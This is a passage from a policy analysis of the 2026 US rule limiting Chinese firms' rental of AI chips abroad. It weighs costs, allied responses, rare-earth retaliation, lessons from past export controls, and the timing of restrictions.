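The government may not use this power to target Americans, and a company incorporated in the United States generally counts as American, even if its parent is Chinese. A customer can also hide its code and data from the provider, in which case the agencies might learn the scale of a project but not how a new training method worked.

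The argument is much weaker for data centres that foreign companies own. The US government can give orders to Amazon or Oracle, but it cannot use section 702 to force a British or Singaporean company with no American business to cooperate. Agencies can still spy on such a company by other means, but these are likely to be harder and less complete. The government has a better chance of getting help when an American company runs the data centre abroad, as Oracle does in Johor.

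Most of the computing power that Chinese companies rent is outside the United States, so the rule gives up little of this access. The rule may even increase this access by encouraging those companies to move to American data centres. That is an argument against barring them from renting computing power in the United States, as the Remote Access Security Act would allow.

The argument that rentals let US intelligence agencies learn about Chinese AI work is not very strong. Chinese companies know about American surveillance and can keep their most sensitive work elsewhere. Several of them also publish their models, so anyone can study the results. Supporters of restriction add that knowing about a dangerous model does not stop a company from building it. Only the agencies know how much they have learned from Chinese rentals, and Tan suggests that Congress ask them before cutting off access.

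### Responses to the rule

Malaysia has accepted the rule with reservations. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply and that the rule would give investors "clear direction". According to AsiaOne, Malaysia planned to ask Washington how licensing would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties, then inform all 117 approved data centre projects. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports similar calls for guidance and support for companies.

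By 1 December Johari was also asking the United States to name the companies that import advanced Nvidia chips. Malaysian officials could not enforce the rule because they lacked proper records of the buyers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The request is reasonable, since American officials have threatened to punish countries that tolerate evasion.

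Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position the same day. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepted that American companies making chips in Malaysia may have to export them only to the United States. He rejected any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. His remarks were about chip factories, so they don't establish whether Malaysia would accept limits on the Chinese tenants of its data centres. Anwar also said that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its chip industry, and pointed to a $15 billion Google project.

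Singapore's Prime Minister Wong has said that the country does not want companies to use it to get round American controls, though he was speaking about Megaspeed. The credit fund's withdrawal shows that lenders see a risk in Thailand too. The reported halt on Nvidia shipments did not include Brazil, although Brazil faces the same licence requirement.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as an important step. He said that America's best AI chips are "not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

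*Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia declined to comment on the halt. But Jensen Huang told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December that remote access had not been a loophole and called it "a feature of the last policy", Rogelberg reports.

This is partly true, since BIS knew about the rentals and for years chose not to restrict them. Tan suggests that officials may have had strategic reasons, such as keeping a view of Chinese companies' work and saving the restriction for later. But BIS had already voiced concern about remote access in 2023, which suggests that it did not design the rules to allow it. Huang's point is a good reason to treat companies fairly if they relied on the old policy, but a weak reason to keep the policy.

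### Retaliation through rare earths

China can do serious harm by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets for motors, missiles and many other products. Tan says that China controls 93 per cent of global magnet manufacturing. In 2025, after the United States extended export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, China announced sweeping restrictions on rare-earth exports. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year, but Tan calls this a tactical pause and warns that Beijing could restrict exports again at any time.

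A broad cut-off in response to the November rule alone seems unlikely, because the rule mainly hurts a few large AI developers, allows BIS to license rentals, and leaves the American route open. Beijing has been holding back licensed H200s to make the same companies buy Chinese chips, so it may not entirely mind if they rent fewer American ones. A broad cut-off would also encourage other countries to build their own magnet factories, which would weaken China's position later.

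Smaller measures, such as delaying export licences for particular American companies, are more likely. The danger would grow if BIS refused most applications or Congress closed the American route, because Chinese developers would then have few legal ways to use the best chips. The listing of an Alibaba subsidiary in the same month gives Beijing another grievance.

Even a small chance of a broad cut-off should be counted alongside the more certain costs. To use invented numbers, a 5 per cent chance of a cut-off that cost American manufacturers $20 billion would add $1 billion to the rule's expected cost.

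Supporters see a possible diplomatic benefit as well as a risk. The United States has already used chip licences to bargain for rare earths, and Tan notes that those licences would be worth more to Beijing if Chinese companies could not rent the same computing power instead. Washington could also offer to relax the cloud restrictions in exchange for concessions, but doing so would reduce their security benefit.

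The table sets out the costs of the November rule, with the first two figures as upper limits.

| Cost | Who pays | Size | Certainty | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost chip sales | Nvidia and server makers | $4 billion to $5.3 billion a year if nobody else buys the chips | Low while chips are scarce | Yes, by selling to others or easing the rule |
| Lost rental income | Mostly foreign cloud companies | $4.6 billion to $6.4 billion a year if BIS grants no licences and nobody else rents the chips | Moderate | Largely, because operators can rent to others |
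| Customer checks | Providers and their lawful customers | Small for each large contract; total unknown | High | Future costs only |
| Stalled investment | Operators, lenders and investors | $7.8 billion of loans delayed; losses probably much smaller | High for delay, low for losses | Partly; weak operators may fail first |
| Slower chip deliveries | Buyers in the five countries, especially local cloud companies | Unknown; depends on licensing times | High | Yes, if BIS acts quickly |
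| Buyers choosing Chinese chips | Nvidia and, through lost influence, the US government | At most tens of thousands of H100-equivalents a year for now | Low until about 2028 | Difficult once buyers have changed their software |
| Lost intelligence | US agencies | Probably small, since the American route stays open | Low | Partly, if customers return |
| Rare-earth retaliation | American manufacturers and armed forces | Potentially the largest of all | Low for a broad cut-off | Exports can resume, but lost production is gone |

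## What do earlier export controls show about acting too early, too late or too broadly?

American export controls have tended to fail when foreign companies could supply something nearly as good, and to cost American companies the most when allies did not adopt the same rules. Officials have also been slow to change thresholds as technology improved. Six earlier cases support these points, though in most of them the rule's effect is hard to separate from other influences. Rented computing power differs usefully from all six because a provider can end a customer's access within minutes, whereas nobody can recall an exported item.

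### Encryption software

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications. Until the end of 1996 the State Department licensed encryption software as a munition. From 1992 it readily approved mass-market programs only if their keys were 40 bits or shorter. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

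In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape, which used a 40-bit key. It took eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. From the start of 1997 the US government allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the exporter promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds. The government dropped most of the export limits in January 2000.

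Foreign substitutes were easy to find by 1999, when a team led from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. Australian programmers wrote the software that became OpenSSL, which much of the web still uses. Allies gave US controls some support. In December 1998, 33 countries agreed to control mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits, but each decided for itself how strictly to apply the controls.

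The rule did weaken the encryption that most foreigners used, because most people kept whatever came with their browser. The value of the resulting intelligence is secret, and nobody knows how many sales American companies lost. The National Research Council, which advises the government, recommended freer export of 56-bit products in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), so officials had good advice more than three years before they dropped the limits. The rule was still doing damage in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could make many websites fall back on export-grade keys still in their software.

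### Computer speed limits

In the 1990s, the Commerce Department tried to keep fast computers away from foreign nuclear weapons designers and codebreakers. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), adjusted for the bit length of the operation, much as total processing performance (TPP) is for chips today. From January 1996, exporting a computer to China, Russia, India or certain other countries required a licence if its speed exceeded 2,000 MTOPS for a military user or 7,000 MTOPS for a civilian one.

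In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart proposed a test for setting the speed above which computer exports are controlled. The threshold should be above the speed of machines that foreigners can easily buy or build, since those can't be controlled, and below the speed that the most dangerous uses require. If the machines foreigners can easily get become fast enough for those uses, no threshold will work.

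Ordinary computers improved quickly, but Congress made the rules harder to change. After reports that American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, it passed a law in 1997 requiring exporters to notify the government before selling these countries anything above 2,000 MTOPS. The president had to wait 180 days before raising that figure, long enough for processor speeds to rise by about a quarter if they double every 18 months. By 1999 Apple was advertising its Power Mac G4 desktop as a computer the government classed as a weapon. Officials then raised the licence threshold several times, to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002. That was 95 times the 1996 limit for military users, equivalent to doubling it every 11 months.

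The Government Accountability Office published *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* in December 2000. The performance limit applied to each machine, so a buyer could link many slower computers to get the same performance without a licence. The controls probably made it harder to buy large single machines, but there is little public evidence that they held back a weapons programme. American designers had developed most of their nuclear weapons on much slower computers.

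BIS has partly learned this lesson, since the remote-access rule counts linked data centres together.

### Commercial satellites

In the mid-1990s, American companies helped Chinese engineers investigate two failed launches of American-made satellites on Chinese rockets. Many in Congress feared that this help would also let China build better missiles. In 1998 Congress passed a law that put commercial satellites under the State Department's rules for arms exports, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), from March 1999.

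The rules covered satellites and their parts, and applied to sales to allies as well as to China. A European manufacturer that used an American component needed American permission to sell the finished satellite abroad. Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) reports that a single transaction usually needed several licences, and that the process even delayed NASA when one of its contractors had a European supplier.

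The American share of the market then fell, though estimates of how much vary widely. Via Satellite (2000), a trade magazine, gives figures for contracts to build geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) and Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) give figures from the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group. Via Satellite (2009) uses figures from another trade group, AIA, and The Space Review compares average shares before and after the change.

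| Figures | Earlier US share | Later US share |
|---|---|---|
| Geostationary contracts (Via Satellite) | 75% (1995 to 1999) | 38% (January to July 2000) |
| Satellite Industry Association (Los Angeles Times) | 75% (before the change) | 45% (December 2000) |
| Satellite Industry Association (Via Satellite) | 61% (2000) | 41% (2005) |
| AIA (Via Satellite) | 73% (before the 1998 law) | 27% (after it) |
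| Average share (The Space Review) | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (since then) |

The Satellite Industry Association gives two figures for 2000, 45 per cent and 61 per cent. One may count new orders and the other revenue, which partly comes from satellites ordered two or three years earlier. CSIS, a Washington research centre, uses a different starting point, 63 per cent for 1996 to 1998. There are also few orders. If customers order 25 large satellites in a year, each order accounts for four percentage points.

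The Space Review says export rules played a significant part in the fall but were not its only cause. Worldwide revenue from making satellites fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, so companies were competing for less work. The euro lost about 30 per cent of its value against the dollar between January 1999 and October 2000, which made European satellites much cheaper for foreign buyers. European manufacturers were also merging into larger, more competitive companies.

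The exchange rate cannot explain why the loss lasted, because the euro had recovered by 2005, when the American share was 41 per cent. Manufacturers also changed their products because of the rule. European companies began to design satellites without American parts and advertise them as "ITAR-free", and the first went into orbit in April 2005. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes a later one, which the European operator Eutelsat planned to launch on a Chinese rocket. China's launch price was up to 40 per cent below that of Western competitors.

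For a 2007 study, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Air Force Research Laboratory asked American space companies, among other things, where export controls kept them out of foreign markets. The answers reflect the companies' opinions, and a company that has lost an order may prefer to blame export controls rather than its own price. The controls probably caused a substantial part of the decline, but these sources are not enough to determine whether it was a third or two-thirds.

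US export controls on satellites ended China's business launching American ones, but China still carried out fifteen commercial launches between 2002 and late 2008. It is unknown how much missile technology the controls kept from China. Congress let the president relax them in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control in 2014. By then, some customers had settled on other suppliers. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, had already described the US industry's lost market share as "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

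### The October 2022 chip threshold

BIS wanted to stop China from training advanced AI models on American chips, but not to cut off ordinary computing. Its October 2022 rule therefore covered only chips that reached 4,800 on the scale now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both thresholds.

Within about a month Nvidia had announced the A800, an A100 with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second and its calculating speed unchanged. It later made the H800 the same way, cutting the H100's connection from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. Both chips were legal to sell to China. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Chinese internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year.

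The slower connection did leave less computing power for training. When DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for managing traffic between chips. The remaining 85 per cent were enough to produce a very good model.

BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, which brought both chips under control. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a low TPP but fast memory. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and in January 2026 BIS added a memory limit to its policy for reviewing sales to China. Each revision covered a feature that the previous measure had left out.

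Nvidia clearly made the A800, H800 and H20 because of the rules, but it is less clear how much the rules sped up China's own chip industry. Beijing had been funding that industry for years, and earlier American sanctions had already pushed Huawei to find Chinese suppliers. The controls have held up despite their badly chosen thresholds, mainly because China had no good substitute for Nvidia's chips. Japan and the Netherlands also helped in 2023 by restricting exports of the machines used to make advanced chips.

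### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. It wanted to stop chips from reaching China through other countries, and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Eighteen allies and partners could import chips freely, countries under an arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial, and every other country got a quota.

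Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the quota as 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Every country in the group, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, had the same quota. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain, BIS would presume approval of a country's applications until the country had used up its quota, then refuse the rest. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a country could double its quota by reaching an agreement with Washington. A company that met American security and human rights conditions could also import chips outside the quota.

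Allies objected at once. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 EU countries with quotas, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, while the other ten had none. Members of the parliament complained that this divided the EU's single market. A German company could have bought as many chips as it liked, but would have needed to consider Poland's quota before moving any to Warsaw. In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the European Commission told Washington that the EU was an economic opportunity and "not a security risk". The three Baltic foreign ministers also protested, in the *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

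Nvidia called the AI diffusion rule a "sweeping overreach", according to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions*. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* argued that the rule would weaken the US position in AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, other critics expected foreign competitors to fill the gap left by US suppliers. But Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule essential for competing with China and reducing smuggling, and asked the government to strengthen it.

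The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the rule's burden on companies and its damage to relations with dozens of countries. BIS also promised a replacement, which took 18 months. Morrison Foerster notes that, in the meantime, companies were unsure which parts of the old rule still reflected BIS's views.

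The rule never took effect, so no one knows whether its quotas would have reduced smuggling or driven customers to Huawei. Its withdrawal is only weak evidence that broad rules always fail, because the new president might also have scrapped a narrower rule from his predecessor. But the rule had few defenders, because the outgoing administration issued it in its last week and many allies opposed it.

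Although broad, the rule also had gaps. Its quotas exempted 18 countries, including Japan and Norway, so they would not have limited the chips in Tencent's largest known rental or in ByteDance's Norwegian cluster. The rule could have required a licence to send a model's unpublished weights to China after training abroad, but only if the training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. ByteDance's cluster, running at a realistic 40 per cent of full speed, would need about 19 months to reach that threshold. A developer could also avoid this control by publishing the weights, as many Chinese companies do.

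### The affiliates rule

Until September 2025, a company on the Entity List could often buy through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed by name. The affiliates rule closed this gap by automatically applying the same restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). BIS added their holdings together, so the rule covered a company if two listed companies each owned 30 per cent of it.

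Ten days later, on 9 October, China announced a large expansion of its own controls. It already required licences for some rare earths, and now planned to require them for foreign-made goods if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. China was copying the United States, which had long claimed jurisdiction over foreign goods with American parts. The two presidents met in South Korea at the end of the month, and both governments suspended their measures for a year from 10 November.

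Both governments have now extended those suspensions for two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule on hold until 10 January 2027. China's pause ends on the same date, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. Beijing also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American companies and organisations, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links to the eighth round of trade talks. The two sides are still negotiating a lasting deal.

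The timing suggests that the affiliates rule helped to provoke China, and Chinese officials named it among their complaints, but it was probably not the only cause. China had introduced its first rare-earth controls of the year in April, during a fight over tariffs, and the detailed system that followed the affiliates rule must have taken longer than ten days to prepare. Beijing may have had that system ready and waited for an occasion to use it. China also had good reason to gain bargaining power before a summit.

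BIS does not seem to have expected the affiliates rule to cause much disruption. It estimated that suspending the rule for a year would save companies only 245 licence applications. That number understates the effect, since an exporter may drop a customer without applying for a licence, and it is a poor guide to how a foreign government will react. Although the rule had no obvious technical flaw, BIS suspended it after six weeks because China could withhold something that American manufacturers needed.

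### What the cases have in common

| Case | Foreign substitutes | Did allies join? | First change to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Many | Partly, from 1998 | After more than four years |
| Computer speed | Many at lower speeds | Partly | After more than three years |
| Satellites | Yes, mainly European | No | After about 15 years |
| October 2022 chips | Few | Yes, on chipmaking machines | After one year |
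| AI Diffusion Rule | Few | No; many protested | Abandoned after four months |
| Affiliates rule | Varied by product | No | Suspended after six weeks |

The availability of substitutes seems to matter most. European companies could already build good satellites in 1999, so customers who disliked the American rules could buy from them, whereas Nvidia's customers in 2022 had no comparable alternative. CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* studies the satellite controls for lessons about newer technologies such as AI. The comparison is useful if readers keep this difference in mind, and the two cases would be much more alike if Huawei overcame its shortage of memory.

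Allied support matters partly because allies often make the substitutes. France had no reason to turn away satellite customers on America's behalf. For chips, Washington has relied less on allies' agreement, because the foreign direct product rule lets it control chips made in Taiwan. The rule gives it more power than it had over satellites, but does not make foreign governments willing to help with inspections or prosecutions.

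Thresholds changed fastest when officials could change them without Congress. The satellite rule lasted so long partly because it was set by statute, as was the 180-day wait for computers. BIS corrected its 2022 threshold in a year, though that was long enough for Chinese companies to buy many chips. This is a reason to leave technical limits to regulation, as both versions of the Remote Access Security Act do.

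None of the six cases is a clear example of acting too early, but that may reflect which cases people remember. These six are famous because companies lost money, governments quarrelled or officials changed their minds, while controls that prevent something without such trouble get little attention. For example, the Dutch government has kept the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only ASML makes, from China since 2019. This control has probably done more to limit Chinese chip production than any of the six did to achieve its own aim. A fair sample would include many more controls of this kind, so the cases here can suggest why some controls fail but not how often controls fail.

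### Why rented computing power is different

A government that restricts exports of satellites or computers too late cannot get back those already sold. With rented chips, the operator can close the customer's account and rent the same chips to someone else. A late rule can still cut off existing customers, so waiting does less harm than it did in the earlier cases.

Customers, however, can copy finished models as easily as encryption software. A rule that takes effect a month after a model's training ends can affect only the next model, or the large-scale use of rented chips to run the finished one.

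BIS also depends on the operator to close the account. An operator that needs neither new American chips nor American investors could keep serving the customer, just as a foreign buyer in 1998 could keep using an American computer.

Cloud access is also easier to restore than a lost export market. Satellite manufacturers that had replaced American parts had little reason to redesign their products again when the rules changed. A Chinese developer that lost its rented Nvidia chips in November could return to them in March with the same software. Returning becomes harder the longer the restriction lasts, because the developer will adapt its software to Huawei's chips and the cloud operator will sign long contracts with other customers.

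BIS will probably need to revise its limit for rented chips at least as often as officials revised the computer limits. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that rate, BIS would have to raise its limit from 12 million TPP to 36 million within a year to keep it at the same share of the stock. But developers also keep learning to train better models on the same chips, which is a reason to lower the limit. Officials in the 1990s knew that the computer limit had to go up and only had to decide how fast, while BIS will also have to decide whether to raise or lower its limit.

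## Is it better to restrict early or to wait?

The United States probably did not act too early when it restricted rentals abroad in November 2026. China was already making its own chips about as fast as its factories allowed, so waiting another year would have done little to keep it dependent on American ones. Whether to restrict now or wait is still an open question for data centres in the United States, which the remote-access rule does not cover, and for existing rentals abroad, which BIS may still license.

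People disagree about timing mostly because their forecasts differ. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from a law and economics research centre, treats "timelines and predictions" as central to the whole dispute over chip exports. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 chip rules as a bet that time favoured the United States, even as China hurried to replace American technology. A government that holds back a restriction is also betting that China will still need American chips when the restriction is imposed.

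### The case for waiting

Tan wrote in May 2026 that the United States could use cloud controls to curtail China's AI quickly if it became more threatening, but "can pull this lever only once". A developer that loses its rented chips for the first time is unprepared, because its engineers have written their software for Nvidia's hardware. Afterwards it will keep some Chinese chips and software that runs on them, so each further cut-off would do less damage than the last. "Only once" is a little too strong, since operators can restore access and cut it off again.

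Tan also doubts that cutting off access early would gain much, because INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips are orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model. That is true of the largest models, but those chips could still perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek-V3 needed. Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan could perform more than six times as many as INF Tech's.

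Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that postponing an irreversible decision, such as flooding a valley for a dam, can be worthwhile if better information is on the way. Cutting off rentals is partly irreversible, because Chinese engineers who switch to Huawei's chips will still know how to use them if the US later lifts the restriction. But waiting is also partly irreversible, because a model can't be recalled once a developer has trained and downloaded it.

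Waiting also has option value only if officials learn something in the meantime, and BIS learned very little. It asked for comments on regulating cloud providers in October 2023 but did not begin listing the countries where Chinese companies rent chips until August 2026. During those nearly three years, as far as King knew, providers gave the government no figures on how much they rented to Chinese companies.

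Threatening a restriction can sometimes achieve more than imposing it. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that sanctions often succeed before anyone imposes them, because a government that intends to give in would rather do so before suffering the damage. Tan similarly argues that the Remote Access Security Act could help Washington win concessions even if BIS never used its new powers. Steady rare-earth exports are the obvious concession to ask for.

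This works only if Washington wants something that Beijing can grant. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a scholarly article on export controls against China, quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, describing a different aim, which is to impose costs on adversaries and over time "degrade their battlefield capabilities". An unused restriction doesn't advance that aim, because Chinese developers keep the computing power.

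Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains that a country at the centre of an economic network can both cut others off and watch what they do. If it cuts them off too often, they leave and it can no longer do either. Jack Lew, then Treasury Secretary, warned in 2016 that overusing financial sanctions could drive business away from the dollar.

Switching suppliers can take a long time, though. After China held back rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan looked for other sources, and China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from roughly 90 per cent to 60 per cent over about a decade. If Chinese developers replaced American chips that slowly, an early restriction would keep working for many years.

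### The case for acting

Waiting makes a restriction more expensive because companies keep signing new rental contracts. SemiAnalysis forecasts that rentals will double by 2029, and a seven-year contract signed next month would run until 2034. Most of the bank lending to data centres in Southeast Asia has come in the past two years, so a restriction in 2024 would have affected far fewer lenders.

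Washington's leverage may also shrink if it waits, because a threat to take something away has less force as China wants it less. Tan, who gives both sides, says this leverage is already waning: Beijing has required technology companies to use more Chinese chips, responded coolly to the offer of H200s and is reportedly considering its own limits on chip imports.

Threats can also lose credibility. Timothy Peterson's *Sending a Message* (2013), a study of American sanctions threats, found that governments were less likely to give in when the United States had recently backed down against someone else. The US record on rentals was weak. The House's first remote-access bill had stalled in the Senate, and Commerce had shelved a draft rule on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, so a Chinese company could reasonably have concluded that no restriction was coming.

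Supporters say the November rule has changed that. In a statement published by the Select Committee on the CCP, John Moolenaar said the rule "sends a message" that America is serious about closing loopholes. According to Rhodium Group, BIS issued it days before President Trump left to meet President Xi in Shenzhen. The US could therefore no longer bargain at the meeting by threatening to issue the rule, but issuing it probably made future threats more credible.

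### A small model of the choice

Suppose that denying Chinese developers rented computing power is worth 1 this year, 2 next year and 4 the year after, because AI keeps getting more capable. Each figure includes all later use of the models a developer would train that year, so it already accounts for models that outlast a ban. Suppose also that China gets good substitutes two years after it has a reason to develop them.

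If the restriction gives China its reason to develop substitutes, the two years begin when the United States acts. If China is developing them anyway, the substitutes arrive at the end of the second year whatever the United States does.

| | The restriction prompts China to develop substitutes | Substitutes arrive at the end of year two anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
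| Wait a year, then restrict | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 |
| Restrict half now and the rest in a year | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |

Waiting a year doubles the benefit if it delays Chinese substitutes by a full year, and loses a third of it if it doesn't delay them at all. The actual delay could be somewhere in between. If it is *d* years, waiting is worth 2 + 4*d*, compared with 3 for restricting early. On these numbers, waiting is better if it delays the substitutes by more than three months.

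The answer depends heavily on how fast the value of denial grows. If it multiplies by *k* each year, restricting now is worth 1 + *k* and waiting is worth *k* + *dk*², where *d* is the number of years by which waiting delays the substitutes. Waiting is therefore better if *d* is above 1/*k*². If the value tripled every year, a six-week delay would be enough. If it grew by only about 26 per cent a year, the rate at which SemiAnalysis expects overseas leasing to grow, waiting would have to delay the substitutes by more than seven months.

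The model also assumes that a government that waits will act when the year is up. If the chance of that is only 80 per cent, waiting is worth 0.8 × (2 + 4*d*), and the break-even delay rises from three months to just over five. If the chance is 50 per cent, waiting is better than restricting now only if it delays the substitutes by more than a year.

If the restriction prompts substitutes and the value of denying access doubles every year indefinitely, waiting one more year always looks better, and the government never acts. Anyone who argues for waiting therefore has to say what would justify ending the wait.

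The bottom row of the table is closest to what the United States has done, since Chinese companies can still rent from American data centres. That approach is nearly as good as restricting everything now, but only if the other restrictions follow. Once the two years have begun, postponing the remaining restrictions no longer gains any time. The best argument for waiting is that the two years may not have fully begun, because a company that can move its work to an American data centre has less reason to switch to Huawei.

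### Does restricting rentals speed up Chinese chips?

People who think American controls lead China to replace American chips with its own can point to Huawei's rapid growth. *Escape Velocity*, a forecast by the consultancy Futurum Group, puts Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips at $340 million in late 2023 and $4.73 billion in late 2025. *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, says that the controls have accelerated China's efforts to close the gap. It also reports that restrictions on the H20 chip cost Nvidia $5.5 billion.

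That is growth of about 3.2 times a year, close to the growth in the world's stock of AI computing power, so Huawei may have just grown with the market. Futurum Group also lists both China's SMIC and Taiwan's TSMC as makers of the processor in Huawei's Ascend 910C, so part of the growth did not come from Chinese factories. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports only a correlation between export controls and faster Chinese chip production.

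Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed, after Nvidia's official exports paused. This is clear evidence that controls change whose chips Chinese companies use, but weaker evidence that they increase the number of Chinese chips, because Huawei could have taken the lead without making more chips than it otherwise would have.

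Huawei's history is the best evidence of a causal effect. TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 in 2019, and Huawei had little reason to switch manufacturers until American sanctions cut it off. Press reports collected in *Hard Then, Harder Now* called those sanctions a "lethal blow". But in August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. Wilse-Samson, in *High Technology Competition*, describes this as a sign of China's determination to innovate around the controls, however costly and inefficient the result.

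China also began building up its own chip industry long before the chip controls. Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries* dates the national chip plan to 2014, with a $26.1 billion fund and the goal of leading every part of the industry by 2030. More recently, Beijing has kept most of the licensed H200s out of the country to make companies buy Chinese chips. If Beijing turns away American chips it could have, it is unlikely to slow its own programme just because Chinese companies can rent some in Malaysia.

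In the short run, cloud controls can hardly increase Huawei's output, because Huawei already sells what it makes, and new orders from companies such as ByteDance would not relieve its shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Over several years, more orders could help pay for new factories, but American controls on chipmaking machines would still make expansion slow and expensive.

Cloud controls could matter more for software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Renting Western chips lets them avoid that software. If ByteDance's best engineers lost access to Nvidia chips, they would have to spend their time getting Huawei's chips to work, and other Chinese companies could benefit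 from the improvements.

Waiting a year to restrict access would probably have delayed Chinese substitutes by less than three months. This is a judgement based on the memory shortage and Beijing's treatment of the H200, since nobody has measured the effect directly. It could be wrong if software turns out to be a bigger obstacle than memory.

Forecasts differ on when the substitutes will arrive. Futurum Group expects China to stop depending on foreign AI processors in 2027 or 2028, whereas Epoch AI expects Huawei's memory shortage to ease only towards 2030. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire also argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should therefore stay. Epoch AI's estimate is more persuasive because it counts the memory Huawei needs, while Futurum Group relies partly on revenue. In the model, if substitutes arrived after three years regardless of US policy, restricting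 now would be worth 7 and waiting a year would be worth 6.

### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's December 2026 note compares two courses the United States could take. In the transactional scenario, the United States lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, it enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies could use.

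| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls would leave China with at least 40 per cent less computing power than the transactional approach in both 2027 and 2030. This suggests that the restriction would keep working for much longer than two years, which favours acting early.

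But Rhodium Group treats the growth of Chinese production separately from US policy. If strict controls caused the fast growth and the transactional approach would have kept it slow, Rhodium Group's figures would put the American advantage in 2030 at 5 times under either policy. The only gain from strict controls would be a larger lead before 2030. This is the argument for waiting, and it depends on the same doubtful claim that controls speed up Chinese production.

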